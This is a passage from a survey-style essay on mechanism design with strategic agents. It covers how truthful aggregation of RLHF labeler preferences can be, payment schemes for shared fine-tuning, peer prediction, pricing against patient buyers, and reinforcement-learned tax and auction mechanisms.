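in expected reward per response from the finished model. Only preferences too weak to stand out from the estimation error are worth exaggerating, so the gain shrinks as the error does. The constant left out here depends heavily on how strong preferences can be. If the total reward of a response can reach 1, it includes a factor of about 5, and if it can reach 5, the factor is about 150. Labelers with very strong preferences nearly always choose the same way, which reveals little about exactly how strong those preferences are.

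The factor κ measures how well a labeler's comparisons cover everything the model might do. If only one comparison in 100 involves a difference in humor, the error in the labeler's weight for humor is about ten times as large as it would be if every comparison did. The developer needs 100 times as many labels to compensate.

Most guarantees for learning from stored data require good coverage only of the best policy. Here the data must cover every policy, because a lie could push the model toward behavior that nobody would have chosen if all the labels had been honest. That behavior depends on what the other labelers report, and the guarantee must hold whatever they report. If the others are honest, the data must cover only the policy that the algorithm would learn from honest labels. The developer picks the comparisons in both cases, so labelers cannot affect the coverage. A company loses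 this protection if it trains on ratings from users who write their own prompts.

### What the median costs

If labelers are honest, the algorithm's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms, constants and a coverage factor for the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median when welfare depends on the average. The second comes from estimation error. With ten features and 100 labelers, the first term is about 0.32, and the second falls to the same size only when each labeler provides about a million labels. At that point a labeler can gain only about 0.003 by lying if κ is 1.

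The two terms are equal when n = k³, whatever the number of features. Ten labelers would each have to provide only about 1,000 labels, but the first term is then 1. A thousand labelers would each have to provide a billion. No labeler will judge even a million pairs of responses, so the bound as it stands has little bearing on realistic projects.

The factor k in the second term looks avoidable. The proof replaces the labelers' true weights with estimates one at a time and adds up all k errors. But if every estimate is within 0.1 of the true weight, the median is also off by at most 0.1. When the comparisons test every feature equally well, we can use this to replace k with about √d. The terms then match at n = dk, which is a feasible 1,000 labels per labeler for 100 labelers and ten features.

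The first term has a more serious problem because it relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of labelers grows, which happens only if the two coincide in the population. Suppose 60 percent of people have a weight of −1 for some feature and 40 percent have a weight of 2. The average is 0.2, so the developer should set the feature to 1, but the median is −1, so the algorithm sets it to −1. Average welfare from this feature is −0.2 instead of 0.2, and recruiting more labelers will not change that. Kleine Buening and colleagues require only that very large weights be rare, which is true of this population. Their welfare bound therefore needs a further condition, such as weights spread symmetrically around the average. Without it, the algorithm may repeatedly favor a majority with weak preferences over a minority with much stronger ones.

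### Voting on responses

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) avoid the voting theorem in a related way. They again assume that people's rewards are weighted sums of features, but they treat each choice the finished model will face between two responses as a separate issue. The developer works out which response each person would prefer, then settles the choice by any rule under which an extra vote for a response never hurts it, such as taking a majority vote or following the preference of one person drawn at random.

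These rules are exactly truthful because people can affect each choice only by taking a side. A person's total reward is the sum over all the choices, so voting for the wrong side on any of them can only reduce it. The model doesn't need to be able to set every feature separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a single model with somewhat random responses can give everyone the same expected reward as the draw, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

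They leave out how a developer estimates preferences. The developer cannot ask everyone about every future prompt, so it has to predict most votes from a limited number of labels. One label then influences many predicted votes, and noise can again make lying worthwhile.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis also makes ordinary RLHF look less vulnerable. They show that if labelers always choose the response they prefer, even if only slightly, and the training prompts are like those in use, pooled RLHF has the same average effect as a vote on each choice, so it is truthful. The finding that existing methods are open to manipulation rests on different assumptions about honest labeling and the finished model. In the Bradley–Terry model, an honest labeler with a weak preference for b picks it only 56 percent of the time and can exaggerate by picking it more often, whereas a labeler who already picks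 b every time has no room to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues' finished model gives each response with a probability that reflects its support, while the method in the two-labeler example always gives the response with the highest estimated average, so a small lie can reverse its choice.

Votes still don't show how much people care. Suppose nine people slightly prefer one response, by 0.1 each, and a tenth person prefers the other by 100. A majority vote always picks the response the nine prefer, and a random draw picks it nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare from such a draw can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. This is worse than the earlier guarantee of 1/k because they measure rewards relative to a coin toss between the two responses, so a bad choice counts as a loss.

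They found nothing so extreme in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot responses, where the random draw lost only a limited share of welfare. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, some of whom ended up worse off than under a coin toss, whether the developer used ordinary RLHF, the random draw or the choice with the highest total welfare. A developer could guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse this option but do not show that it is truthful, and people could probably benefit by overstating how much a response would harm them.

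### Charging for influence

The voting theorem does not apply when participants can be charged payments. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share the cost of one customised model. Each group submits a complete reward model and reports how many members it has. The provider maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving the model too far from its original behaviour.

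Suppose two groups have one member each, and the original model gives responses X and Y equally often. Group A values X at 1 and Y at 0.5, and group B values them the other way round. With a standard penalty, honest reports leave the model unchanged. The table shows what happens if A falsely reports that it values Y at 0 and pays a version of the VCG price that includes the penalty.

| Group A's report | Chance of X | Value to A | A pays | A's net gain |
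| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 50% | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| Y is worthless | 62% | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

The lie raises the model's value to A by 0.06 but raises A's payment by 0.09. Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can always gain by lying if it values some responses more than others and gives all of them at least some value. With payments, honesty is best whatever the other groups report, including about their size. If the reward models that reach the training process contain errors of up to 0.05, a group of ten can gain at most 1 in total by lying, or 0.1 per member.

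The main difficulty is the amount of computation required. To calculate what a group owes, the provider has to train another model without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. The provider could stop these runs early, which keeps the mechanism truthful but may lead it to pay groups instead of charging them. It could also reuse intermediate versions of the main model, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of truthfulness. A payment rule that needs less computation is unlikely to exist, because Sun and colleagues show that, under common penalties, any other truthful payment can differ from theirs only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

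The researchers tested the payments on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They first used one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones, then groups that wanted different qualities in summaries. A group gained by overstating its size or its disagreement with the other group only when there were no payments. The researchers generated the lies themselves and tried only these two kinds.

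VCG prices make sense for customers who want a say in a shared model, but not for hired labelers, who expect payment for their work and would not pay to influence a model they may never use. Labelers also submit individual labels rather than a finished reward model, so a developer would have to estimate their preferences first.

### Giving accurate labelers more weight

In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) offer labelers influence over training instead of money. In each of T periods, every labeler reports the probability that customers will prefer one response to another. The developer trains on a weighted average of these reports, observes what customers actually prefer, and reduces each labeler's weight in proportion to the squared error of their report.

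A labeler scored by squared error minimizes their expected error by reporting what they believe. If they believe the probability is 0.7, they expect an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, 0.25 from reporting 0.9 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Hao and Duan prove that over T rounds, the developer's loss compared with always relying on the best labeler is of order √T. If the developer weights all labelers equally, the loss is of order T, because the developer never learns which labelers to trust.

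Honesty is exactly optimal only for labelers who want to maximise their own weight before the developer divides it by the total. But a labeler's influence depends on their share of the total weight, which does not rise in proportion to their own weight. Labelers who care about their share might therefore distort their reports slightly to avoid risk, though the effect should be small when weights change slowly.

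Although Hao and Duan motivate their model with labelers who want to pull the system toward their own preferences, they make the more important assumption that labelers value weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real labelers would care about the finished model. A labeler with a political agenda could report accurately for months to build up weight, then use it to slant the finished model. In Hao and Duan's model, no labeler would do this, because slanted reports reduce future weight and bring no benefit.

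This assumption also explains why the two papers' results on medians differ. In Hao and Duan's model, the median is not truthful because each labeler wants the developer to use their report. They all converge on the same number, which need not reflect anyone's opinion. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, labelers do not care whose weight is the median as long as it has the sign they want.

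### Paying labelers to agree

The main temptation for many hired labelers is to answer without reading. A developer can discourage this by paying labelers according to whether their reports match, which is called peer prediction. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) give the example of two people who label pictures as cats or tigers. Both animals are equally common, each person is right 90 percent of the time, and looking at a picture carefully takes 0.1 units of effort. The developer pays each person a fixed amount if their labels agree and charges each the same amount if they differ.

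If one labeler sees a cat, the other also sees a cat with probability 0.82. The table shows a labeler's expected earnings, minus effort, when the other labeler is honest.

| Accuracy of both | Payment for agreeing | Look and report honestly | Answer without looking | Look and lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.74 |
| 90% | 5/32 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.26 | 0 | −0.46 |
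| 80% | 5/32 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.16 |

A payment of 5/32, or about 0.16, is the smallest that covers a labeler's cost of looking when accuracy is 90 percent. If accuracy is only 80 percent, that payment is too small to cover the cost. A payment of 1 works for any accuracy above about 66 percent but is much more expensive, so a developer who does not know how accurate its labelers are has to overpay to be safe.

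The mechanism of Han and colleagues, DRAM, reduces this overpayment as the developer learns.

1. At the start, the developer obtains some correct labels from outside and pays labelers well for matching them.
2. It uses the reports to estimate how often labelers agree, and sets payments with a safety margin that covers the uncertainty in these estimates.
3. It keeps these payments for a period, then updates the estimates and reduces the margin. Each period is twice as long as the last.

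For N labelers and T tasks, total overpayment is of order N√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no mechanism of this kind can guarantee a lower order. With ten labelers and a million tasks, the overpayment is about 10,000, compared with a million for the labelers' effort. Throughout the run, with high probability, each labeler does best by being honest as long as the others are honest.

Labelers can collect the payment without looking at the responses if they all give the same answer, as can workers who are paid to match the majority's grade. The guarantee also covers only myopic labelers, who consider only their immediate payment. A labeler who plans ahead could pretend to be 80 percent accurate for a while and lead the developer to raise the payment from about 0.16 to 0.21.

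Peer prediction is harder to apply to preferences than to pictures, because there may be no correct labels to start from. It also requires that each labeler's own view help predict what others will say. If people's tastes were unrelated, a labeler who liked a response would have no idea whether the next labeler would like it too, and no payment for agreement could make honesty better than guessing. Even where the method works, labelers may care about the finished model as well as their pay, in which case the developer would have to pay them enough to outweigh whatever they could gain by influencing it.

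### Do labelers lie to steer models?

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have shown paid labelers misreporting their preferences to change how a language model behaves. Hao and Duan used randomly generated preferences, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treated the choices in their real data as honest.

The closest evidence comes from users of recommendation systems. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants listened to music. Beforehand, the researchers told half of them that they would later receive personalized recommendations, and told the others only that the study would use their behavior to learn about musical tastes. The two groups behaved differently, and the researchers argue that participants were not simply trying to please them. In an accompanying survey, many users said they "game" their algorithms, though a sizeable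 share said they did not want to manipulate them.

People also try to influence systems they share with others. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) cites research on Uber drivers who coordinated the times they logged on and off to affect surge prices. Its own user study found that people respond to algorithms with systematic biases, so their behavior may differ from what a model of perfectly rational agents predicts.

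A music listener shapes their own recommendations, and a driver can earn more the same evening. By contrast, a paid labeler who is one of thousands has little influence over a model and may never use it, so carelessness seems a more likely problem than strategy. Strategic labeling is more plausible where a few departments share a customised model, or where an organised group rates a public chatbot's answers in large numbers. The guarantees for individual labelers do not cover such a group, which can move the median as well as the average if enough members coordinate.

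## Far-sighted agents and agents that learn

Patience strengthens some of these mechanisms and undermines others. The grim trigger mechanisms rely on sellers wanting recommendations in later rounds, because expulsion doesn't deter a seller who cares only about the current round. DRAM, which pays labelers for agreeing, relies on labelers being short-sighted, because a far-sighted labeler can accept lower earnings now to raise later payments.

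Economists describe an agent's patience with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. γ can also represent the probability that the agent will still be participating in the next round. The sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), is the agent's horizon, or roughly the number of rounds it cares about. The horizon is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

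### A buyer who refuses good prices

Some auctions on advertising exchanges have only one bidder, so the seller's revenue depends entirely on its minimum price. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, model a seller who offers the same buyer a price in every round, which the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer knows the seller's algorithm and, in the simplest case, has a fixed private value v for each item. The seller's strategic regret over T rounds is then vT minus its revenue.

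Suppose v is 0.8 and the seller first offers a price of 0.5. The seller then charges 0.75 in every later round if the buyer accepts, or 0.25 if the buyer refuses. The totals over 10,000 rounds without discounting are as follows.

| Buyer's first move | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue | Seller's regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts 0.5 | 500 | 7,500 | 500 |
| Refuses 0.5 | 5,499 | 2,500 | 5,500 |

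Refusing costs the buyer 0.3 and earns it about 5,000. Over a long run, refusing is profitable whenever γ is above 0.375, so even a fairly impatient buyer would refuse.

Standard bandit algorithms have the same weakness. A buyer who accepts only prices below 0.05 leads UCB to estimate that higher prices earn nothing, and the faster the algorithm learns this, the sooner the buyer profits. The seller's ordinary regret is still small, because a price just below 0.05 was the best one against a buyer who refused anything higher.

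Amin and colleagues prove that no seller can avoid this if the buyer is patient enough. Without discounting, the argument is as follows.

1. For each possible value, find the buyer's best strategy against the seller's algorithm.
2. Build a mechanism for a single sale. It asks for the buyer's value, simulates all T rounds with the best strategy for that value, picks one round at random and repeats that round's outcome.
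3. Honesty is best in this mechanism. A buyer who reports a false value gets the average gain from playing another buyer's strategy, which cannot exceed the gain from its own best one.
4. The seller's average loss per round therefore equals its loss in a truthful single sale to a buyer it knows nothing about.

That loss cannot be small for every value. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best a seller can do in a single sale is to charge 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average, while the average value is 0.5. The loss must be at least 0.25 for some value, so regret can reach at least T/4. With discounting, the same argument gives a quarter of the buyer's horizon. (The published bound is a twelfth.)

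The grim trigger mechanisms achieve low regret against sellers who do not discount, but they have two advantages over a seller facing one buyer. Customers provide evidence about each item, and the item's seller does not control that evidence. A rival can also replace a seller who misbehaves. In the pricing problem, the buyer's refusals are the only evidence and nobody else wants the item.

### Making a refusal expensive

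If the buyer discounts future rounds, the seller can make it wait for a lower price. Amin and colleagues start at a price of 1 and lower it slightly after each refusal, so the buyer has to give up many rounds to reach a very low price. This method's regret is at most of order √T times the buyer's horizon. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) proves that any method that only lowers its price until the first acceptance has regret of at least order √T, even with honest buyers. The paper's own method searches faster but repeats each refused price for several rounds before lowering it.

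Suppose the seller in the example drops its price from 0.5 to 0.25 only after 19 refusals in a row. A buyer with a γ of 0.9 and a value of 0.8 then does better by accepting 0.5 at once. A buyer with a value of 0.51 would still refuse, since refusing gives up only 0.01 per round. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's search takes smaller steps as it narrows, so refusing a price just below the buyer's value soon saves very little.

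*Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) reports that, for a buyer with a fixed value and a fixed discount factor below 1, the best possible regret is of order ln ln T, which a later algorithm achieves. For a million rounds, ln ln T is only about 2.6. The hard part is therefore the buyer's patience, since learning a single fixed value takes very little data.

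### Delaying the use of data

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* extends this idea to any repeated game in which a leader commits to an action and an agent responds. The leader waits D rounds before using what it observes. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the agent could gain from round D onward is worth at most

ε = γᴰ/(1 − γ)

today. The agent will therefore never give up more than ε in the current round to mislead the leader. The table shows the delay that keeps ε at or below 0.01, next to the number of refusals the seller would need to demand in the pricing example.

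| γ | Horizon | Refusals needed | Delay needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 234 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,392 | 11,508 |
| 1 | Unlimited | No number is enough | No delay is enough |

A simple way to add the delay is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, but this can multiply regret by D. Collecting data in batches is often better. For pricing, it gives regret of order √T plus the horizon, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million rounds and a γ of 0.99, that sum is about 1,100.

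Delay makes the agent's response nearly optimal, but a nearly optimal response can still mislead the leader. Suppose a guard learns which buildings an attacker values by watching which one it attacks. When two buildings are almost equally attractive, the attacker loses almost nothing by choosing either, so its choice is weak evidence of which it prefers. The learning algorithm has to allow a margin of error around every such observation. The leader must also know roughly how patient the agent is, although the paper gives versions for pricing and guarding that try several delays at once, with more regret. In *Learning to Lead*, the leader combines delay with a search for the agent's preferences, and reaches regret of order √T without seeing the agent's actions.

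### Limiting each agent's influence

A designer can also leave the timing alone and make each agent's effect on the outcome small. Computer scientists developed a precise version of this idea, differential privacy, to protect people whose records are in a database. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, define it in a form suited to mechanisms. A randomized mechanism M is ε-differentially private if

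E[u(M(t))] ≤ e^ε × E[u(M(t′))]

for every non-negative function u of the outcome and any two lists of reports, t and t′, that differ in only one agent's report.

Privacy implies approximate truthfulness. Let u be an agent's true utility, between 0 and 1, and let t contain its lie and t′ its honest report. Lying then gives the agent at most e^ε times its honest utility. For ε up to 1, e^ε is at most 1 + 2ε, so the agent gains at most 2ε by lying, whatever the other agents report. Privacy also limits what organized groups can gain, which most of the earlier guarantees do not. If k agents lie together, each gains at most about 2kε, as long as kε is small.

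For example, suppose a software company asks 1,000 people what its product is worth to them, up to a maximum of 1, and then sets one price for everybody. It picks each possible price with probability proportional to a weight, exp(ε × revenue/2), where revenue is what that price would earn if the reports were true. Changing one report changes the revenue at any price by at most 1, so it changes each weight, and the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and each probability by a factor of at most e^ε. The company still usually picks a good price. If ε is 0.1, it is about 148 times as likely to pick a price that would earn 400 as one that would earn 300.

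This approach is weak because every report is nearly optimal, including false ones. Suppose only those two prices are possible, and they are equally likely when a person with a value of 0.9 reports honestly. By reporting 0.6, this person lowers the apparent revenue at 0.8 and raises the chance of the lower price to 51 percent. The expected gain is 0.003, and lying helps no matter what the others report. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) repeats the objection that lying can be a dominant strategy under such mechanisms. If thousands of people lie for this tiny gain, the company's data become worthless.

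Pai and Roth suggest making the report binding, so that people buy exactly when their reported value is at least the price. The person who reports 0.6 then misses the product whenever the price is 0.8, and expects to gain 0.204 instead of 0.25. Honesty is still only approximately optimal, because someone with a value of 0.81 loses only 0.01 by missing a sale at 0.8.

### When other bidders react

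Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, point out that differential privacy alone is not enough in repeated auctions, because it compares two datasets that differ in one entry, and one lie can change many later bids. If a bidder lowers its bid today, tomorrow's price may change slightly, other bidders may respond to that price, and their bids then affect later prices. The paper's algorithm adds noise to running totals of past bids in a way that also limits these knock-on effects.

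They combine this with a direct cost of lying, which comes from having the seller draw the price at random in a small share of rounds. If this happens with probability q and the price is uniform between 0 and 1, a bidder who bids b instead of its true value v expects to lose q(v − b)²/2. If q is 0.1 and no single bid can improve the bidder's future payoff by more than 0.0005, the bidder never bids more than 0.1 away from its true value.

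The seller's regret is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and a factor for the bidders' patience. Reducing the average loss to 0.01 per round would take about 100 million rounds. In return, bidders can be patient, provided that each takes part in only a small share of the rounds and does not see the results of auctions they did not join. The first condition seems reasonable for a large marketplace, but the guarantee no longer holds if the marketplace publishes its past prices.

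### Manipulation with a budget

Agents who can manipulate only a limited amount fall between myopic agents and those with unlimited patience. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader, such as an insurer, who sets incentives for a follower whose private type is a single number ζ. In each round, the leader announces an estimate z of ζ and the incentives that go with it. The follower then chooses an action, which the leader observes with some noise.

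Let m be the difference between the follower's action and its best response for the current round. Apart from a constant, the follower's cost in that round is

Dm² + q(z − z*)²,

where D and q are positive constants and z* is the estimate the follower would like the leader to have. This is never the true type, unless that is zero. The budget C limits the expected total of Dm² over the run. The leader's regret is proportional, up to constants, to the total of its squared errors plus the total of m².

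Güçlü and colleagues prove that the best regret a leader can guarantee is of order

max(log T, min(C, T)).

Over a million rounds, a budget of 10 doesn't change the order of the regret, because noise alone adds about 14 to the regret. A budget of 1,000 gives regret of about 1,000, and a budget proportional to T gives linear regret. A simple average of past observations, corrected for the effect of the leader's own estimates, achieves this rate without requiring the value of C.

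The lower bound comes from imitation. In one of the paper's cases, D is about 1.44, q is about 0.077 and z* is three times the true type, so a follower of type 1 wants the leader to believe its type is 3. Suppose the leader learns every type accurately from honest behavior. The follower can imitate type 1.1 by shifting its action by 0.046 in every round, which loses it about 0.003 per round. The leader's estimate then rises to 1.1, which gains the follower about 0.030.

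The leader cannot detect this, because a real follower of type 1.1 would produce the same data. Small imitations always benefit the follower, since the loss from imitating shrinks with the square of the gap between the two types, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to the gap. With a budget of C, the follower can imitate a type about √(C/T) away. The leader is then wrong by that amount in each of T rounds, so its squared errors add up to about C. The log T term comes from ordinary sampling error, which is about 1/t in round t even without manipulation.

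A patient follower gains from imitation in every round, so it has no reason to stop. Something outside the model therefore has to enforce the budget, and audits or a limit on how far reported actions may vary could do this. Güçlü and colleagues also fix the form of the incentives, which prevents the leader from punishing suspicious behavior. A leader who could change the incentives might do better.

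They also show that some manipulation can help a leader who learns badly. In their example, the leader looks only at the latest observation and scales it incorrectly, so it estimates 0.462 on average for a follower of type 1. The follower wants an estimate of 3, and with a budget of 0.0003 per round it moves the average to 0.476. This is closer to the true value of 1, so the leader's regret falls, but only from 0.1461 to 0.1457 per round by the paper's formula. With a budget of 0.01, regret rises to 0.1546. The leader could gain much more by correcting its scale.

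### Users who misinform their own software

Many advertisers tell a program, or proxy, what an ad is worth to them, and the proxy learns to bid for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, ask whether users should tell their proxies the truth. Each proxy keeps its regret low for the goals its user reports, which may seem to favor honesty.

They show that it often is not, using an example in which two firms produce the same good at a true cost of 0.5 per unit. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity. Each firm reports its cost to its proxy, and the proxies adjust their quantities until neither can improve.

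| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0.5 (honest) | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.375 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Firm 1 makes its proxy produce too much by understating its cost. Firm 2's proxy learns to expect this and cuts back, which more than makes up for firm 1's loss from overproducing. When both firms lie optimally, they earn lower profits than if both had been honest, and their customers pay less.

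This weakens the usual appeal to the revelation principle, which lets a designer collect honest reports and play the equilibrium for everyone. In the earlier two-bidder auction, halving each reported value was safe because one bidder's report did not change what the designer did with the other's. Learning proxies react to one another, so a user's report also changes how the rival's proxy behaves. Kolumbus and Nisan report that with such proxies, users prefer to report honestly when winners pay their own bids and gain by lying in a second-price auction, which reverses the textbook result.

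*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives an exact condition for proxies that follow a fixed rule. The most a user can gain by lying to its proxy is the payoff from the best action any report could produce, minus the payoff from the action an honest report produces. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since choosing a report means choosing one of those actions. The condition is useful because it separates the quality of a proxy from the incentive to lie to it. For example, a proxy that always bids 0.1, whatever its user reports, is a poor bidder, but its user gains nothing by lying to it.

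Safety limits can tempt users to misreport their values. Suppose a user with a value of 0.8 faces a rival whose bid is uniform between 0 and 0.5, and the winner pays its own bid. The best bid is 0.4, for an expected gain of 0.32. If the proxy may bid at most 40 percent of the reported value, an honest report limits the bid to 0.32 and the expected gain to 0.307. The user can raise the limit to 0.4 by reporting a value of 1. Dube proves that if a limit changes what the proxy does after an honest report, and some other report still allows the best action, then honesty is not optimal.

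Dube also tested language models from five providers as bidding proxies and found that users gained by inflating their reports with every one. Dube imposed the bidding limit in these tests, so they confirm that the models follow the arithmetic but not that users of existing products have much to gain. The theory also assumes that the other users' proxies stay fixed. Dube presents Kolumbus and Nisan's auction results as a special case of the theory, but the theory does not seem to cover the two firms, where the gain comes from the rival's reaction.

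### Playing against a learner

A learning proxy is also predictable, and an opponent who knows its rule can plan around it. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who leans toward the side where dives would have worked best so far. Suppose a goal is worth 1 to the kicker, a save is worth −1, and the goalkeeper uses a common learning rule with a step size of 0.001. One kick to the left raises the chance of a dive to the left from 50 to 50.05 percent. The kicker then shoots right, which has an expected gain of 0.001 and brings the goalkeeper back to 50 percent. By repeating this pair of kicks, the kicker gains about 500 over a million kicks.

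In a game like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the kicker's extra gain cannot exceed the goalkeeper's regret, so it is at most of order √T if the regret is. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that errors in the goalkeeper's records often do not hide its pattern well enough to remove this gain. If the errors average zero, have finite variance and meet some further conditions, and the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the kicker can still gain on the order of √T. The kicker must know the learning rule and actively exploit it, since under similar conditions a fixed strategy gains at most a constant.

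A loss of about 0.001 per kick hardly matters. The danger is greater when both sides can gain or lose together, because low regret no longer limits what the opponent can take. For example, the buyer who trains UCB to offer 0.05 gains an amount proportional to T, while the seller's ordinary regret stays small.

### Paying a learner to change course

A leader may also want to steer an agent that is still learning. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) studies a leader who can pay an agent for its actions in an MDP, where the agent's choices affect both parties and the next state. Suppose a factory's clean process costs it 0.2 more than its dirty one. The leader knows neither this cost nor what the factory will eventually learn to do. Helou proposes two phases.

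1. For each state and action, the leader searches for the smallest payment that makes the agent choose that action. It offers 0.5 for a batch of episodes, and if the factory usually chooses the clean process, it tries 0.25 in the next batch, then 0.125, and so on.
2. The leader pays these amounts and uses reinforcement learning to find which actions are worth buying.

The smallest payment that gets an agent to change its action equals what the agent gives up by changing. A leader who pays this amount therefore takes the agent's loss into account, so the leader's best policy also maximizes their combined welfare. Helou proves that the average welfare loss per episode shrinks toward zero.

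The agent's regret must be of order at most T^κ for some κ below 1, whatever payments the leader offers. Each batch must visit every state about T^α times, with α larger than κ. If the agent's regret over a million episodes can reach 1,000, a batch with only 500 visits would be useless, because the agent could choose wrongly in all of them.

The published conditions do not seem quite strong enough. They allow κ = 0.5, α = 0.6 and a search that locates each payment to within T^(−0.25), or about 0.03. Near the right payment, each wrong choice adds only about 0.03 to the agent's regret, so the agent could make more than 30,000 wrong choices without exceeding a regret of 1,000, while a batch contains only about 4,000 visits. The proof would work if the agent's regret had to be small within every batch, which is a stronger requirement.

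In Helou's simulation, a subsidy for a cleaner action reduces pollution and raises welfare when the agent learns by trial and error. The subsidy is fixed in advance to match the agent's cost, so the simulation does not test a method for finding the right payment.

The assumption of low regret also excludes a far-sighted agent. If the factory refuses 0.5 throughout the first batch, it gives up 0.3 each time, or about 1,200 in total. If the leader then concludes that the factory needs more than 0.5 and still considers the clean process worth buying, the factory earns at least 0.3 extra in each later episode, or at least 270,000 over 900,000 episodes. A factory that understood the scheme would therefore refuse the 0.5, like the buyer who refuses a good price.

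## Mechanisms found by reinforcement learning

A designer can also use reinforcement learning before any real agent takes part. The learner proposes a rule, simulated agents respond to it, and the learner changes the rule based on the outcome. Garrido-Merchán describes mechanism design as the counterpart of reward design. An engineer writes a reward function for one program and expects the program to find the policy with the highest reward, whereas a designer writes rules for several self-interested agents and gets an equilibrium. An agent that gains by lying then corresponds to a program that exploits a badly written reward.

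### An outer loop and an inner loop

The search uses two nested loops. Simulated agents adapt to the current rule in the inner loop, and the designer adjusts the rule in the outer loop to improve the outcome the agents reach.

The designer has to let the agents adapt before judging a rule. Suppose workers who produce l units keep (1 − τ)l after tax at rate τ, and the effort lowers their payoff by l²/2. They do best by producing 1 − τ, so tax revenue is τ(1 − τ), which peaks at 0.25 when τ is 0.5. If the designer assumes that workers will go on producing 1 unit, as they would without tax, a rate of 100 percent seems to maximize revenue, but it raises none once the workers adapt and stop producing.

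In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents together with a planner that sets their tax rates. The agents gather wood and stone, trade and build houses over ten tax years. Each tax change alters what the agents are trying to maximize, which makes training unstable. The researchers therefore introduced labor costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the agents to random tax rates before the planner began to optimize.

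In a one-step economy, the planner's taxes closely matched those given by the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal in that setting. In the larger simulation with four agents, the planner's taxes beat Saez's by 8 percent on a welfare measure that favors low earners, and by 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a 16 percent gain on equality multiplied by productivity.

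The planner taxed middle incomes more heavily than high ones, and high earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell in low-rate brackets. They did not do this under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income. The reported gains account for this tax avoidance, but only for the kinds the simulated agents discovered. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

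Later simulations are much larger. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, one has ten thousand households and another has a thousand. In the smaller one, the reported output per person is four times what Saez's taxes achieve. A gain that large probably has more to do with the simulator than with taxation.

The same survey describes a way to search for mechanisms while keeping them exactly truthful. In 2021, Brero and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train sequential price mechanisms, in which the seller visits buyers one at a time and offers each a list of prices for the remaining items. A buyer's choice cannot change the prices on its own list, so it does best by taking what it really wants. The learner decides only whom to visit next and what to charge, and the mechanism is truthful whatever it decides. These mechanisms came close to the best possible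 welfare with up to 20 buyers and five items. In 2024, Ravindranath and colleagues extended the approach to bundles, and their mechanisms earned up to 13 percent more revenue than the best separate auctions for each item.

Both kinds of search need a simulator or a known distribution of values. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, instead let the designer observe how agents play under each rule it tries. The designer uses a set of linear inequalities to test whether the observed play could be socially optimal for some plausible utility functions, then adjusts the rule to reduce the violations. The method converges to the rule with the smallest violation, but the agents must play an equilibrium of each game separately. A patient agent, like the buyer who refuses good prices, could play badly under one rule to get a better rule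 later.

### Recommending strategies to players with private goals

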